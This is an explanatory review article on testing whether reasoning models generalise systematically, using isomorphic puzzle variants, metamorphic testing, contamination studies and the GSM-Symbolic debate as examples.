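# Testing systematicity in reasoning models with isomorphic task variants

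## Systematicity, and why one version of a task cannot show it

Systematicity means that someone or something able to solve one task can also solve others that have the same structure or recombine the same parts. A person who can work out which of three friends is the shortest can normally do it for any three friends. Researchers test whether the same holds for language models by giving a model several versions of one problem and comparing its answers.

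Suppose a model is asked, "Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cho. Who is shortest?" It can solve this by applying a rule about orderings. "Taller than" is transitive, so Ana is also taller than Cho, which makes Cho the shortest. The model can also solve it by recalling a similar text, since schoolbooks and websites contain many puzzles about three people's heights. Both methods give the correct answer, "Cho", so the answer doesn't show which one the model used.

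### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The term "systematicity" comes from a debate about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by links whose weights change as the network learns. Today's language models descend from such networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn started from the observation, which is hard to deny, that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Most later writers use "John" and "Mary" in this example.

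Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined someone learning English from an enormous phrase book. The learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because one can memorise any entry without the rest. Native speakers never have gaps like that in their grammar, though they do in their vocabulary, as Fodor and Pylyshyn granted. Many people know the word "cat" but have never come across "deciduous conifer".

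Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that sentences have parts. Suppose a speaker knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb. The speaker can then form all four sentences, "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thoughts have parts in the same way, and that "punctate minds", which can think only unrelated thoughts, do not exist.

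They extended the point to inference, which makes it relevant to testing reasoning. They claimed that nobody can infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer P from "P and Q". A footnote makes an exception for inferences of the same logical type that differ in complexity, for instance because one has much longer premises. It would not be very surprising if a mind could make the shorter inference but not the longer one.

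In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, the unit that stands for "John loves Mary" has no parts, and its label helps the designer but has no effect on how the network runs. A designer can build a network with both that unit and the one for "Mary loves John", or with only one of them, and the theory allows either. It would also allow a mind whose inferences depend on something irrelevant, such as the day it acquired the premises. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism could at best describe the hardware on which a symbol-processing mind runs.

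Fodor and Pylyshyn did not say that a network could never behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a toy language to show the difference between behaving systematically and explaining why that behaviour occurs. The language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A machine could store all four as a list and behave faultlessly. But it could just as well have stored only three, so if every mind that speaks the language has all four, the list cannot explain why.

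One well-known reply to the argument is that symbol systems can be unsystematic too. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells the philosopher Aizawa's example of a symbol-processing machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". The machine builds its sentences out of parts but is still unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that somebody has to add such a ban on purpose, and that a symbol system without one is systematic by default. That seems a fair answer if the question is which theory predicts the pattern with fewer extra assumptions, but it means giving up the idea that having parts guarantees systematicity. Researchers still dispute whether newer networks have met the original challenge.

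In machine learning, the word has taken on a weaker meaning. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) defines systematic generalisation as the ability to solve new problems by recombining known elements, which describes what a system does but leaves open why. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) distinguishes a model whose internal structure follows the rules of a language from one that merely computes the function those rules would give, and treats systematicity as one of several behavioural tests for the latter. The four-sentence list would pass such a test. Testing behaviour has this limitation, but it makes systematicity a question that an experiment can answer.

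### Four sources of a right answer

A model that answers "Cho" may have drawn on any of several things, and they predict different behaviour elsewhere.

The model may have memorised the answer because this exact puzzle was in its training text with "Cho" next to it. Or it may have memorised a solution pattern. After many puzzles with the same layout, it could have learned to answer with the person named last. This works for any three names, but it fails if someone swaps the two statements to get "Ben is taller than Cho, Ana is taller than Ben".

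Background knowledge could also produce the right answer, though it would help little with a question about three strangers. It would be enough for one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples: turtles are slower than rabbits, rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. They used it to argue that "slower than" must mean the same thing in both premises. The example would be useless as a test of reasoning, because anyone who knows what a Ferrari is can supply the conclusion without reading the premises.

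The general rule takes the relations in the puzzle and returns the person at the bottom, whoever the people are and whatever order the statements come in.

The line between a solution pattern and a general rule is not sharp. "The last person named is the shortest" is itself a rule, but a narrow one. A broader pattern might still work when the statements are swapped but fail with four people, and an even broader one might fail only with forty. For most purposes, it is more useful to ask how wide a range of variants a model's method solves than whether the method counts as a rule.

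### Why the written reasoning does not settle it

Most of the strongest current systems are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that show their working. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026, but says the science of what these models are actually doing is far from settled.

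If the working were a faithful record, a tester could read it to see which source the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it is, from a test much like the puzzle about Ana. Models were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" separately. Sometimes a model said yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time, so the contradiction showed only when the question was also asked in reverse. This happened at rates of up to 13% among the production models in the study. It was already rare in the reasoning models by early 2025, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on.

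### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Web crawlers collect a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems. Fine-tuning sets contain similar questions and answers. Some developers deliberately add test items to raise their models' scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and old discussions can remain after exact copies are deleted.

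Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because few developers publish their training data. Olmo 3's data is public, and in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the model's pretraining data and all of its later training data. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, word for word (the Olmo team has since fixed the error). They also looked for what they call semantic duplicates, texts that are worded differently from a test item but share its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a harder set from the site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

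Their training experiments come close to distinguishing a memorised answer from a memorised pattern. They took a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained it further on half of a benchmark with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy on the practised half from about 46% to 63% and barely changed it on the other half, which is what one would expect from memorised answers. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short narratives, accuracy rose from 66% to about 88% on the practised items and to 87% on the unpractised ones, so something the model learned had carried over. Yet its score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat at about 28%, which suggests that it had learned a method that fits MuSR and little beyond it.

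The detective puzzles are weak evidence because the model was near chance on them from the start. The effect also does not appear in every case. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and reworded MBPP exercises also improved scores on a different programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Practice on near-copies can evidently teach either a narrow skill or a fairly broad one, and the score on the practised benchmark does not show which.

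There is also no dependable way to detect contamination from outside. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites an experiment in which testers hid wrong answer options from multiple-choice questions and some commercial models could guess the missing options. This is hard to explain unless the models had been trained on the questions. The paper also cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination and levels of access to the model. A tester can therefore seldom rule contamination out, though this does not make every high score suspect.

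### What a fixed benchmark leaves open

A typical public benchmark has one fixed version of each problem and reports the share a model gets right. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected published results on 52 benchmarks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 27 of them, at least one company's models had reached 80%, and most of the rest were less than two years old. They wrote that it was "generally unknown" whether better models or contaminated data had driven the rise in scores.

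More problems of the same kind would not help if a model can reach the right answer to each one in several ways. A thousand of them would measure its overall accuracy very precisely without showing how much each way contributed. New, unpublished problems are better because the model cannot have memorised their answers. But it can still use solution patterns and background knowledge, and the MuSR result shows how much a pattern can help on problems the model has never practised.

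We can test this by changing the problem. If a model gets its answers from a rule about orderings, changing details that don't matter to the rule should not affect whether those answers are right. Suppose a model has seen only the first puzzle below, and every puzzle asks who is shortest.

| Version | Memorised answer | Pattern: "last one named" | Background knowledge | Ordering rule (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
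| Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cho | Cho | Cho | no help | Cho |
| Dov is taller than Eli, Eli is taller than Fay | nothing to recall | Fay | no help | Fay |
| Ben is taller than Cho, Ana is taller than Ben | Cho | Ben | no help | Cho |
| The mouse is taller than the dog, the dog is taller than the giraffe | nothing to recall | giraffe | mouse | giraffe |

The first puzzle is the base task. The others keep its structure (the relations and the question that determine the answer) but change its surface (the names, story and order of statements). These are called isomorphic variants, though the term needs a more careful definition than "the same puzzle in other words". No single row of the table is enough to show that a model uses the rule. With new names, a memorised answer is wrong, but the pattern still works. The pattern fails when the statements are swapped, but the answer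 is still Cho, so a memorised answer is right. Only the rule gets all four puzzles right, although how much four correct answers prove about a real model is a harder question.

Failures need careful interpretation too, because a model can have a rule and still sometimes make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on easy questions grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family. Random errors could account for most of that drop, because a model that erred at random on 3% of prompts would get all four members of a family right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). To attribute the drop to the change of names or wording, a tester has to show that the model keeps failing on the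 same versions when it tries them again.

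## What two versions must share to count as the same task

The height puzzle stays the same when Ana, Ben and Cho are renamed Dov, Eli and Fay, but it becomes unsolvable when "next to" replaces "taller than", because who stands next to whom doesn't determine who is shortest. Many other changes are harder to judge, and a tester must be able to say which ones preserve the task before counting a wrong answer against a model.

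### The definition

A task consists of objects, relations between them, rules, a question and an answer. In the base task, the objects are Ana, Ben and Cho. The stated relations are that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cho. The rules are that "taller than" is transitive and never holds in both directions. The question is who is shortest, and the answer is Cho.

To make an isomorphic variant, a tester picks a replacement r that gives every old symbol one new symbol and never gives two old symbols the same new one. Applying r throughout the task T produces a new task, r(T). It is an isomorphic variant of T if

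answer(r(T)) = r(answer(T)).

Solving the new version must give the same result as solving the old version and then translating its answer. For example, if the renaming r turns Ana into Dov, Ben into Eli and Cho into Fay, and the answer to the old puzzle is Cho, then the answer to the new puzzle must be r(Cho), which is Fay.

The replacement has to be one-to-one because otherwise two people could become one. If Ana and Ben both became Dov, the first fact would read "Dov is taller than Dov". A one-to-one replacement can also be reversed, so either version could logically serve as the base task. Someone who started with Dov, Eli and Fay would call Ana's puzzle the variant. The base task differs from the variant in that it came first, so it is more likely to be in a model's training data.

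*Names Don't Matter* (2026), a paper on making models insensitive to names, splits the vocabulary into interchangeable symbols, which r may shuffle, and symbols with a fixed identity, which r must leave unchanged. In a computer program, the bound variables are interchangeable. For English, *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) offers a good first guide by distinguishing nouns and verbs, which speakers coin all the time, from words like "all", "some" and "not", which they hardly ever coin. That is why an English speaker can spot the contradiction in "All Jabberwocks flug, but some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what flugging is. Replacing "all" with "some" removes the contradiction.

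Even nouns and numbers cannot always be changed freely. *Twin Worlds* (2026), which tests whether models answer from the documents they are given, replaces an entity only with another of the same type. In *GEB-Bench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the pigeonhole principle, by which two objects must share a place if there are more objects than places, so they can vary the numbers only while the objects still outnumber the places. Swapping letters arbitrarily would break a puzzle about Turkish suffixes, because the vowels in a suffix have to match the vowels before them. In all these cases, the rules depend on some property of the symbols other than their being different from one another.

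Two items can share a pattern without being versions of the same task. In GEB-Bench, for example, models must match a picture with a story that expresses the same pattern, such as recursion. The picture and story are only analogous, because no replacement turns one into the other along with its answer. A model could solve every isomorphic variant of either one and still miss the resemblance.

### Answers that stay and answers that move

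Some changes to a task should leave the answer unchanged, which is called invariance. For example, reversing the order of the two facts about Ana, Ben and Cho should not affect the answer "Cho". Other changes replace symbols in the task and should replace them the same way in the answer, which is called equivariance. Renaming Cho as Fay should change the answer to "Fay".

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) addressed the difficulty of testing software when the correct output is hard to determine. For instance, it can be very hard to check that a path through a large network is the shortest. They proposed running the program again on an altered input whose output should relate to the first in a known way.

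One of their examples is a program that solves systems of equations, such as this one:

- x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 2x + 2y + 3z = 1
- 3x + 3y + 3z = 1

The solution is x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3. Swapping two of the equations should leave it unchanged (invariance). Exchanging the coefficients of x and z should exchange their values, giving x = 1/3, y = 0, z = 0 (equivariance). The program solved the original system correctly but reported no solution when the second and third equations were swapped, because of a bug in the step that chooses which equation to work with next. Substituting the first answer into the equations would not have exposed the bug, since that answer was right.

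Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) apply metamorphic testing to language models in *LGMT*. They give a model some premises and a conclusion, ask whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown, and then ask again after a change that preserves the logic. They use 20 types of change, including renaming, reordering the premises and rewriting a formula. The answer should stay the same, so the tester can find contradictions without knowing which answer is correct.

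Checking consistency misses cases where a model is wrong in the same way on both versions. Zhou and colleagues compared answers with the known labels and found such errors in 14% to 22% of pairs, depending on the model, under their default prompt. Questions with equivariant answers are harder to pass by repeating one answer. A model that always says "yes" is perfectly consistent on "Is Ana taller than Cho?" and all its renamed versions, but one that always says "Cho" to "Who is the shortest?" fails as soon as a renaming makes someone else the shortest. When the tester knows the answers, as with most puzzles, there is no reason to check consistency alone.

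### Twenty-four versions of one puzzle

The names Ana, Ben and Cho can be assigned to the tallest, middle and shortest positions in six ways. Either fact can come first. Both facts can use "taller", or both can use "shorter" with the names reversed. That gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, all with the question "Who is shortest?" Here are seven of them.

| Tallest to shortest | Wording and order | Version | Answer |
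|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cho | "taller", original order | Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cho | Cho |
| Ana, Ben, Cho | "taller", facts swapped | Ben is taller than Cho, Ana is taller than Ben | Cho |
| Ana, Ben, Cho | "shorter", original order | Ben is shorter than Ana, Cho is shorter than Ben | Cho |
| Ana, Ben, Cho | "shorter", facts swapped | Cho is shorter than Ben, Ben is shorter than Ana | Cho |
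| Cho, Ana, Ben | "taller", original order | Cho is taller than Ana, Ana is taller than Ben | Ben |
| Ben, Cho, Ana | "taller", facts swapped | Cho is taller than Ana, Ben is taller than Cho | Ana |
| Ben, Cho, Ana | "shorter", facts swapped | Ana is shorter than Cho, Cho is shorter than Ben | Ana |

In the first four rows everyone keeps their height, so the answer stays the same. The fifth row replaces Ana with Cho, Ben with Ana, and Cho with Ben, so the answer changes from Cho to Ben. The "shorter" versions also reverse the names in each fact. Without that reversal, the base task would become "Ana is shorter than Ben, Ben is shorter than Cho", whose answer is Ana. This is still one of the 24 (the order is Cho, Ben, Ana, with the facts swapped), but a tester who expected "Cho" would mark the right answer wrong. "Ana is taller than Ben, Cho is taller than Ben" is a near-miss variant and falls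 outside the 24. It looks very much like the base task, but it doesn't determine who is tallest, and its answer is Ben.

Each name is the answer to eight versions, so a model that has memorised "Cho" scores 8 out of 24. One that always picks the last person named scores 6, because that person is the answer only in the versions that use "taller" and keep the original order. Getting all 24 right rules out both shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the model has worked out that Ana is taller than Cho. The model could instead look for the person who is never on the taller side of a comparison, which gives the right answer without transitive inference.

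### Same logic, same steps, same effort

Two versions can be "the same problem" in at least three senses. They may have the same logical form, meaning that once the names are matched up, the facts in each follow from the facts in the other, and the questions and answers correspond. They may have the same solution steps, so that changing the symbols in a worked solution to one gives a worked solution to the other. Or they may take the same effort for a particular solver.

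Two versions of a task can have the same logical form but take different steps to solve. Zhou and colleagues give the premises "All birds can fly" and "Tweety is a bird", from which it follows directly that Tweety can fly. They then replace the first premise with the logically equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The natural route is now to suppose that Tweety can't fly, infer that Tweety isn't a bird, and notice the contradiction. Another of their changes adds a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one", which the solver has to recognise and dismiss. All their changes preserved the logic, but in tests of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answers changed in 16% of cases on average after changes to the set of premises and in 34% after changes to the conclusion.

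In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the rules in reasoning problems using standard laws of logic, leaving the facts and the question unchanged. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the problems, about 20 percentage points more than when they answered the originals again. Liu and colleagues argue that the models failed to recognise equivalent logic and that greater difficulty was not the main cause, because answers flipped about equally in both directions between two kinds of rewrite (for o3, 12.5% went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right).

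That comparison shows that the two kinds of rewrite were about equally hard, but not that they were as easy as the originals. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower on a mixed set of rewrites than on the originals, and extra steps could account for a good part of that drop.

In *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, the psychologist Herbert Simon calls two representations informationally equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. They are computationally equivalent if someone can also draw the same inferences from both with about the same amount of computation. His example is a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, with a diagonal and a line dividing it into two squares. To find out whether the two lines cross inside the rectangle, someone with only the axioms of geometry has to prove a theorem, someone with coordinates has to solve two equations, and someone with a drawing only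 has to look.

Even identical steps can take different amounts of effort. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, point out that the Roman and Cyrillic alphabets are nearly isomorphic. Yet a person who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, having practised Russian only in Cyrillic. Larkin and Simon thought training could presumably remove the difficulty, so it depends on both the reader and the text.

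Keating and Caramazza (1975), in *Effects of Age and Ability on Syllogistic Reasoning in Early Adolescence*, measured this with puzzles almost identical to Ana's. They gave 109 boys problems such as "If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then who is best?" and others that used "worse" with the names reversed, then compared the boys with an earlier sample of college students.

| Solvers | Errors with "better" | Errors with "worse", names reversed |
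|---|---|---|
| College students | 17% | 33% |
| Average fifth graders (about 11) | 28% | 43% |
| Bright fifth graders | 7% | 16% |
| Average seventh graders (about 13) | 28% | 35% |
| Bright seventh graders | 6% | 9% |

The same change of wording added 15 points to the error rate of the average fifth graders and 3 points to that of the bright seventh graders. The college students had about ten seconds per problem, and some versions took longer, so their errors don't show that they understood "better" but lacked the rule for "worse". *A Proposed Resolution of Curious Conflicts in the Literature on Linear Syllogisms* (Sternberg, 1978) reports error rates of 1% in Sternberg's own earlier experiments and 7% in two experiments by other researchers, all without such a deadline. With enough time, people can solve versions that differ in effort with almost equal accuracy.

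Psychologists disagreed about the steps people take. Sternberg describes one theory in which people picture the three names in a column, another in which they store two separate statements and never combine them, and his own theory, which combines the two. So a tester can guarantee by construction that two versions have the same logical form, but has to study the solver to learn whether they require the same steps and effort.

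### How testers check that versions match

A program can easily check a small puzzle by listing all six possible orders of Ana, Ben and Cho and crossing out those that conflict with the facts. If one order remains, the person at the bottom is the answer, which should match the translated answer to the base task. "Ana is taller than Ben, Ana is taller than Cho" leaves two orders with different people at the bottom, so the question has no single answer. "Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Ana" leaves no orders. A tester should discard both puzzles. Zhou and colleagues used a solver in this way to remove problems with contradictory premises from one of their three source datasets.

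Liu and colleagues check whether a rewritten logical formula is equivalent to the original by comparing the two formulas' decision diagrams. A decision diagram is a flowchart that branches on whether each basic statement is true, taking the statements in a fixed order, and ends at "true" or "false". Once a program has merged duplicate branches and removed tests that don't affect the result, any two equivalent formulas over the same statements have the same diagram.

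Wording can still make two versions differ in what follows from their premises. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, "My car has four wheels" implies that I own a car, but if "vehicle" replaces "car" in the premise alone, the conclusion no longer follows. They therefore change the formulas first and then have a language model translate the result into English. When the text follows fixed templates, a program can also translate it back, turning "Ben is shorter than Ana" into the ordered pair (Ana, Ben), and compare the pairs with the intended ones. Free prose is harder to check this way, though a program can still check some of its formal properties. For stories that are supposed to be symmetrical, Zhang and colleagues compare the words on either side of the central line.

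Most projects also have people check a sample. Zhou and colleagues drew 360 of the 4,613 cases in which a model had contradicted itself and had GPT-5.4 screen them. It flagged 54, among which human reviewers found 4 bad translations and 1 misread answer. That is a low error rate, about 1.4%, but the reviewers checked only the flagged cases, so the true rate in the sample would be higher if GPT-5.4 missed any errors.

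Checks can be much stricter when a model writes the variants from scratch. *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) pairs problems that come from different sciences but share a solution procedure. Three language models rated each candidate pair from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including logical equivalence and similar difficulty, and a single rating below 3.5 was enough to reject it. Of 429 pairs, 217 passed. Two experts then rated 50 pairs, half of which the models had rejected. Among the 42 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other, the models had accepted one that the experts rejected and rejected three that the experts accepted.

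Such ratings still depend on how finely one describes the steps. One published pair matches a gas-pressure problem with an acidity problem because both require recalling a formula, substituting values and computing. But the gas-pressure problem requires only multiplication and division, while the acidity problem requires a square root and a logarithm.

### Fresh versions from a generator

A tester who can check versions automatically can also produce them automatically. A generator is a program that fills in a template with random choices, and a seed is the number that determines those choices. Other researchers can repeat a test exactly by using the same seed. A new seed will probably produce a puzzle that nobody has seen. With a list of 1,000 names, the template for Ana's puzzle has 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 4 versions, or nearly four billion. A tester can draw a few hundred of them after a model's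 release, so that the model cannot have memorised those particular items.

Publishing the generator weakens this protection. Anyone can run it many times and train a model on the puzzles and their answers. The model may then do well on every new seed because it has learned the template. Similarly, practice on half of the MuSR benchmark raised scores on the other half but not on related detective puzzles. Problems written by a language model raise a similar worry. Abdaljalil and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write theirs, so they left all Anthropic models out of the evaluation.

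Goodwin and colleagues trained small neural networks on pairs of sentences that a program generated in an artificial language. The networks had to classify how the sentences in each pair were logically related. In the larger experiment, which used 478,649 training pairs, some networks did very well on unseen pairs made from the same nouns and verbs, but failed to treat words like "all" and "some" consistently when the nouns and verbs were new. Testing on fresh pairs from the same generator had not revealed this failure.

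Training on variants can help a model generalize. When Liu and colleagues trained models with decision diagrams as an additional input, the models became more consistent across equivalent versions and did better on logical forms absent from their training. A high score on fresh seeds could reflect this kind of improvement or just familiarity with the generator, so a tester also needs versions that the published generator could not have produced.

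## Changing the numbers, names and notation

Researchers can easily make new versions of a problem by replacing its numbers, names or symbols and keeping the rest of the wording. Most of this work uses mathematics problems, because a program can calculate the new answers.

### From a problem to a template

Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, turned problems from American school competitions into templates. In one of them, cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 18 miles per hour, and Beth sets off at the same moment from B towards A at 12 miles per hour. The question is how far from A they meet, and the answer is 27 miles. A tester can make a template from this in six steps:

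1. Mark what can change. Here X replaces 18 and Y replaces 12, while the distance stays at 45.
2. Give each variable a range and state the constraints. X is an even number from 10 to 20, and Y is 30 − X.
3. Write the solution as a formula or a short program. The cyclists approach each other at X + Y miles per hour, so they meet after 45/(X + Y) hours, when Alicia has covered 45X/(X + Y) miles. With the original speeds, this must give the original answer.
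4. Draw values at random.
5. Put the values into the text to get a new question, and into the formula to get its answer.
6. Throw out versions that make no sense.

Here are two versions from this template.

| X | Y | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | Cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 10 miles per hour, and Beth from B towards A at 20. How far from A do they meet? | 15 miles |
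| 14 | 16 | Cities A and B are 45 miles apart. Alicia cycles from A towards B at 14 miles per hour, and Beth from B towards A at 16. How far from A do they meet? | 21 miles |

The constraint Y = 30 − X keeps the answers whole. If the tester drew the two speeds separately, they could get 17 and 12, which give an answer of about 26.4 miles and require harder arithmetic than the original. But the constraint also means that the cyclists always meet after an hour and a half, so a model that had learned to multiply Alicia's speed by 1.5 would solve every version.

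Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built *GSM-Symbolic*, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Their templates often required one number to be divisible by another, so that quantities such as the number of toys came out whole. They read ten random versions of each template themselves. After testing the models, they also reread every question that fewer than two models answered correctly, since a question that almost every model gets wrong may be faulty.

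Renaming Alicia produces an isomorphic variant, but changing the numbers usually doesn't. Replacing 18 with 10 and 12 with 20 does not determine what should replace 27, so the tester has to calculate the new answer instead of translating the old one. One exception is doubling the distance and both speeds. The answer then doubles as well, to 54, so the variant is still isomorphic. Most versions with new numbers share only a solution procedure with the original, and their arithmetic can be easier or harder.

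A template can also fail to test what its designer intended. Another of Yao and colleagues' problems is to find the acute angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees. Their template sets one slope to 1/3, 1/2 or 3/5 and calculates the other to keep the angle at 45 degrees, so a model that has memorised "45" gets every version right.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, started from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that require only the four basic arithmetic operations. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions from each template, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models on these tests, showing each model eight solved examples before every question. The table compares some of the scores.

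| Model (all 2024 or earlier) | 100 original questions | Versions with new names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% |

Changing the numbers lowered performance more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had been in the models' training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

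Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) published a detailed rebuttal of this widely discussed paper in the ICLR Blogposts article *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. They first argued that chance could explain the spread of scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b's best and worst results on the 50 parallel tests, each with 100 questions, were more than 12 points apart. If a model gets each of N questions right with probability p, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its total is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 4.1 questions for Gemma2-9b's average of 79.1%. The actual standard deviation was smaller, at 3.0, probably because the model finds some templates easy in every version and others hard in every version.

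Chance also affects the score on the originals. A model that gets 87 of 100 questions right could have a true success rate from about 79% to 92%, so chance could explain Gemma2-9b's fall to 79.1%, but only barely. When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2), and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Comparing one model per family gave weak evidence of a general decline, with one-sided p-values of 0.023 using the largest model in each family and 0.039 using the smallest.

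Two of those four significant differences may not be real. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b have the same score and standard deviation on the new questions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The same is true of the two versions of Llama3-8b, which differ by 13 points on the originals. This looks like a copying error, which would explain both Gemma-7b's apparent sharp drop and Llama3-8b's apparent improvement.

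### Bigger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new questions had larger numbers. The one template printed in the paper comes from a problem in which a child has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. Its ranges allow 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 balls, so it could not have produced the original question. To see how much the larger numbers might matter, the researchers measured two small models' error rates in plain addition and used them to estimate each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the chance was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

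This is one template out of 100, and Mirzadeh and colleagues had evidence to the contrary. They extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% of them correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, a solution with four equations would be wrong about two percentage points more often on the new versions, but the model's accuracy fell by about eight. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain much of the drop for some models and little of it for others.

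In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that answers should not be treated like coin tosses, because someone who really understands a question should not get it right under one set of names and wrong under another. They accepted that the drops are not statistically significant on their critics' assumptions. Their standard seems too strict as a test of understanding, since people who understand a method still make slips, although Mirzadeh and colleagues think such slips are very rare on questions this simple. But they made a good point that each version should be compared with its own original. Ivanova and colleagues couldn't do this because the paper gave no results for individual questions.

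Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, made that comparison. They reran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical model in which each template has its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 showed a significant drop. They also confirmed that the numbers in the new questions were larger across the whole benchmark, not just in the printed template. As a rough measure of each question's arithmetic load, they added up the logarithms of its numbers. Once they took this load into account, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. That doesn't prove these four drops were entirely due to arithmetic, because a small but real effect can also lose significance when another variable is added.

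Długosz and colleagues then had the eight models write short Python programs, so that a computer did the calculations. Phi-2's gap disappeared, although it had persisted when the model explained its solutions in words. This suggests that Phi-2 could set up the problems but had trouble with the arithmetic. Two others, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, had a gap only with the original prompt and showed no clear sensitivity to large numbers. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for these two was patterns learned in training. The original benchmark had combined several weaknesses in one score.

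GSM-Symbolic also contains questions with an extra clause that should make no difference, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model did significantly worse on these questions, even by Ivanova and colleagues' tests, and o1-preview scored 77.4%. However, these questions are not isomorphic variants, because the solver has to decide whether the added fact matters. For example, the donation is not obviously irrelevant in a question about the price difference between loaves and muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them.

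### Harder problems

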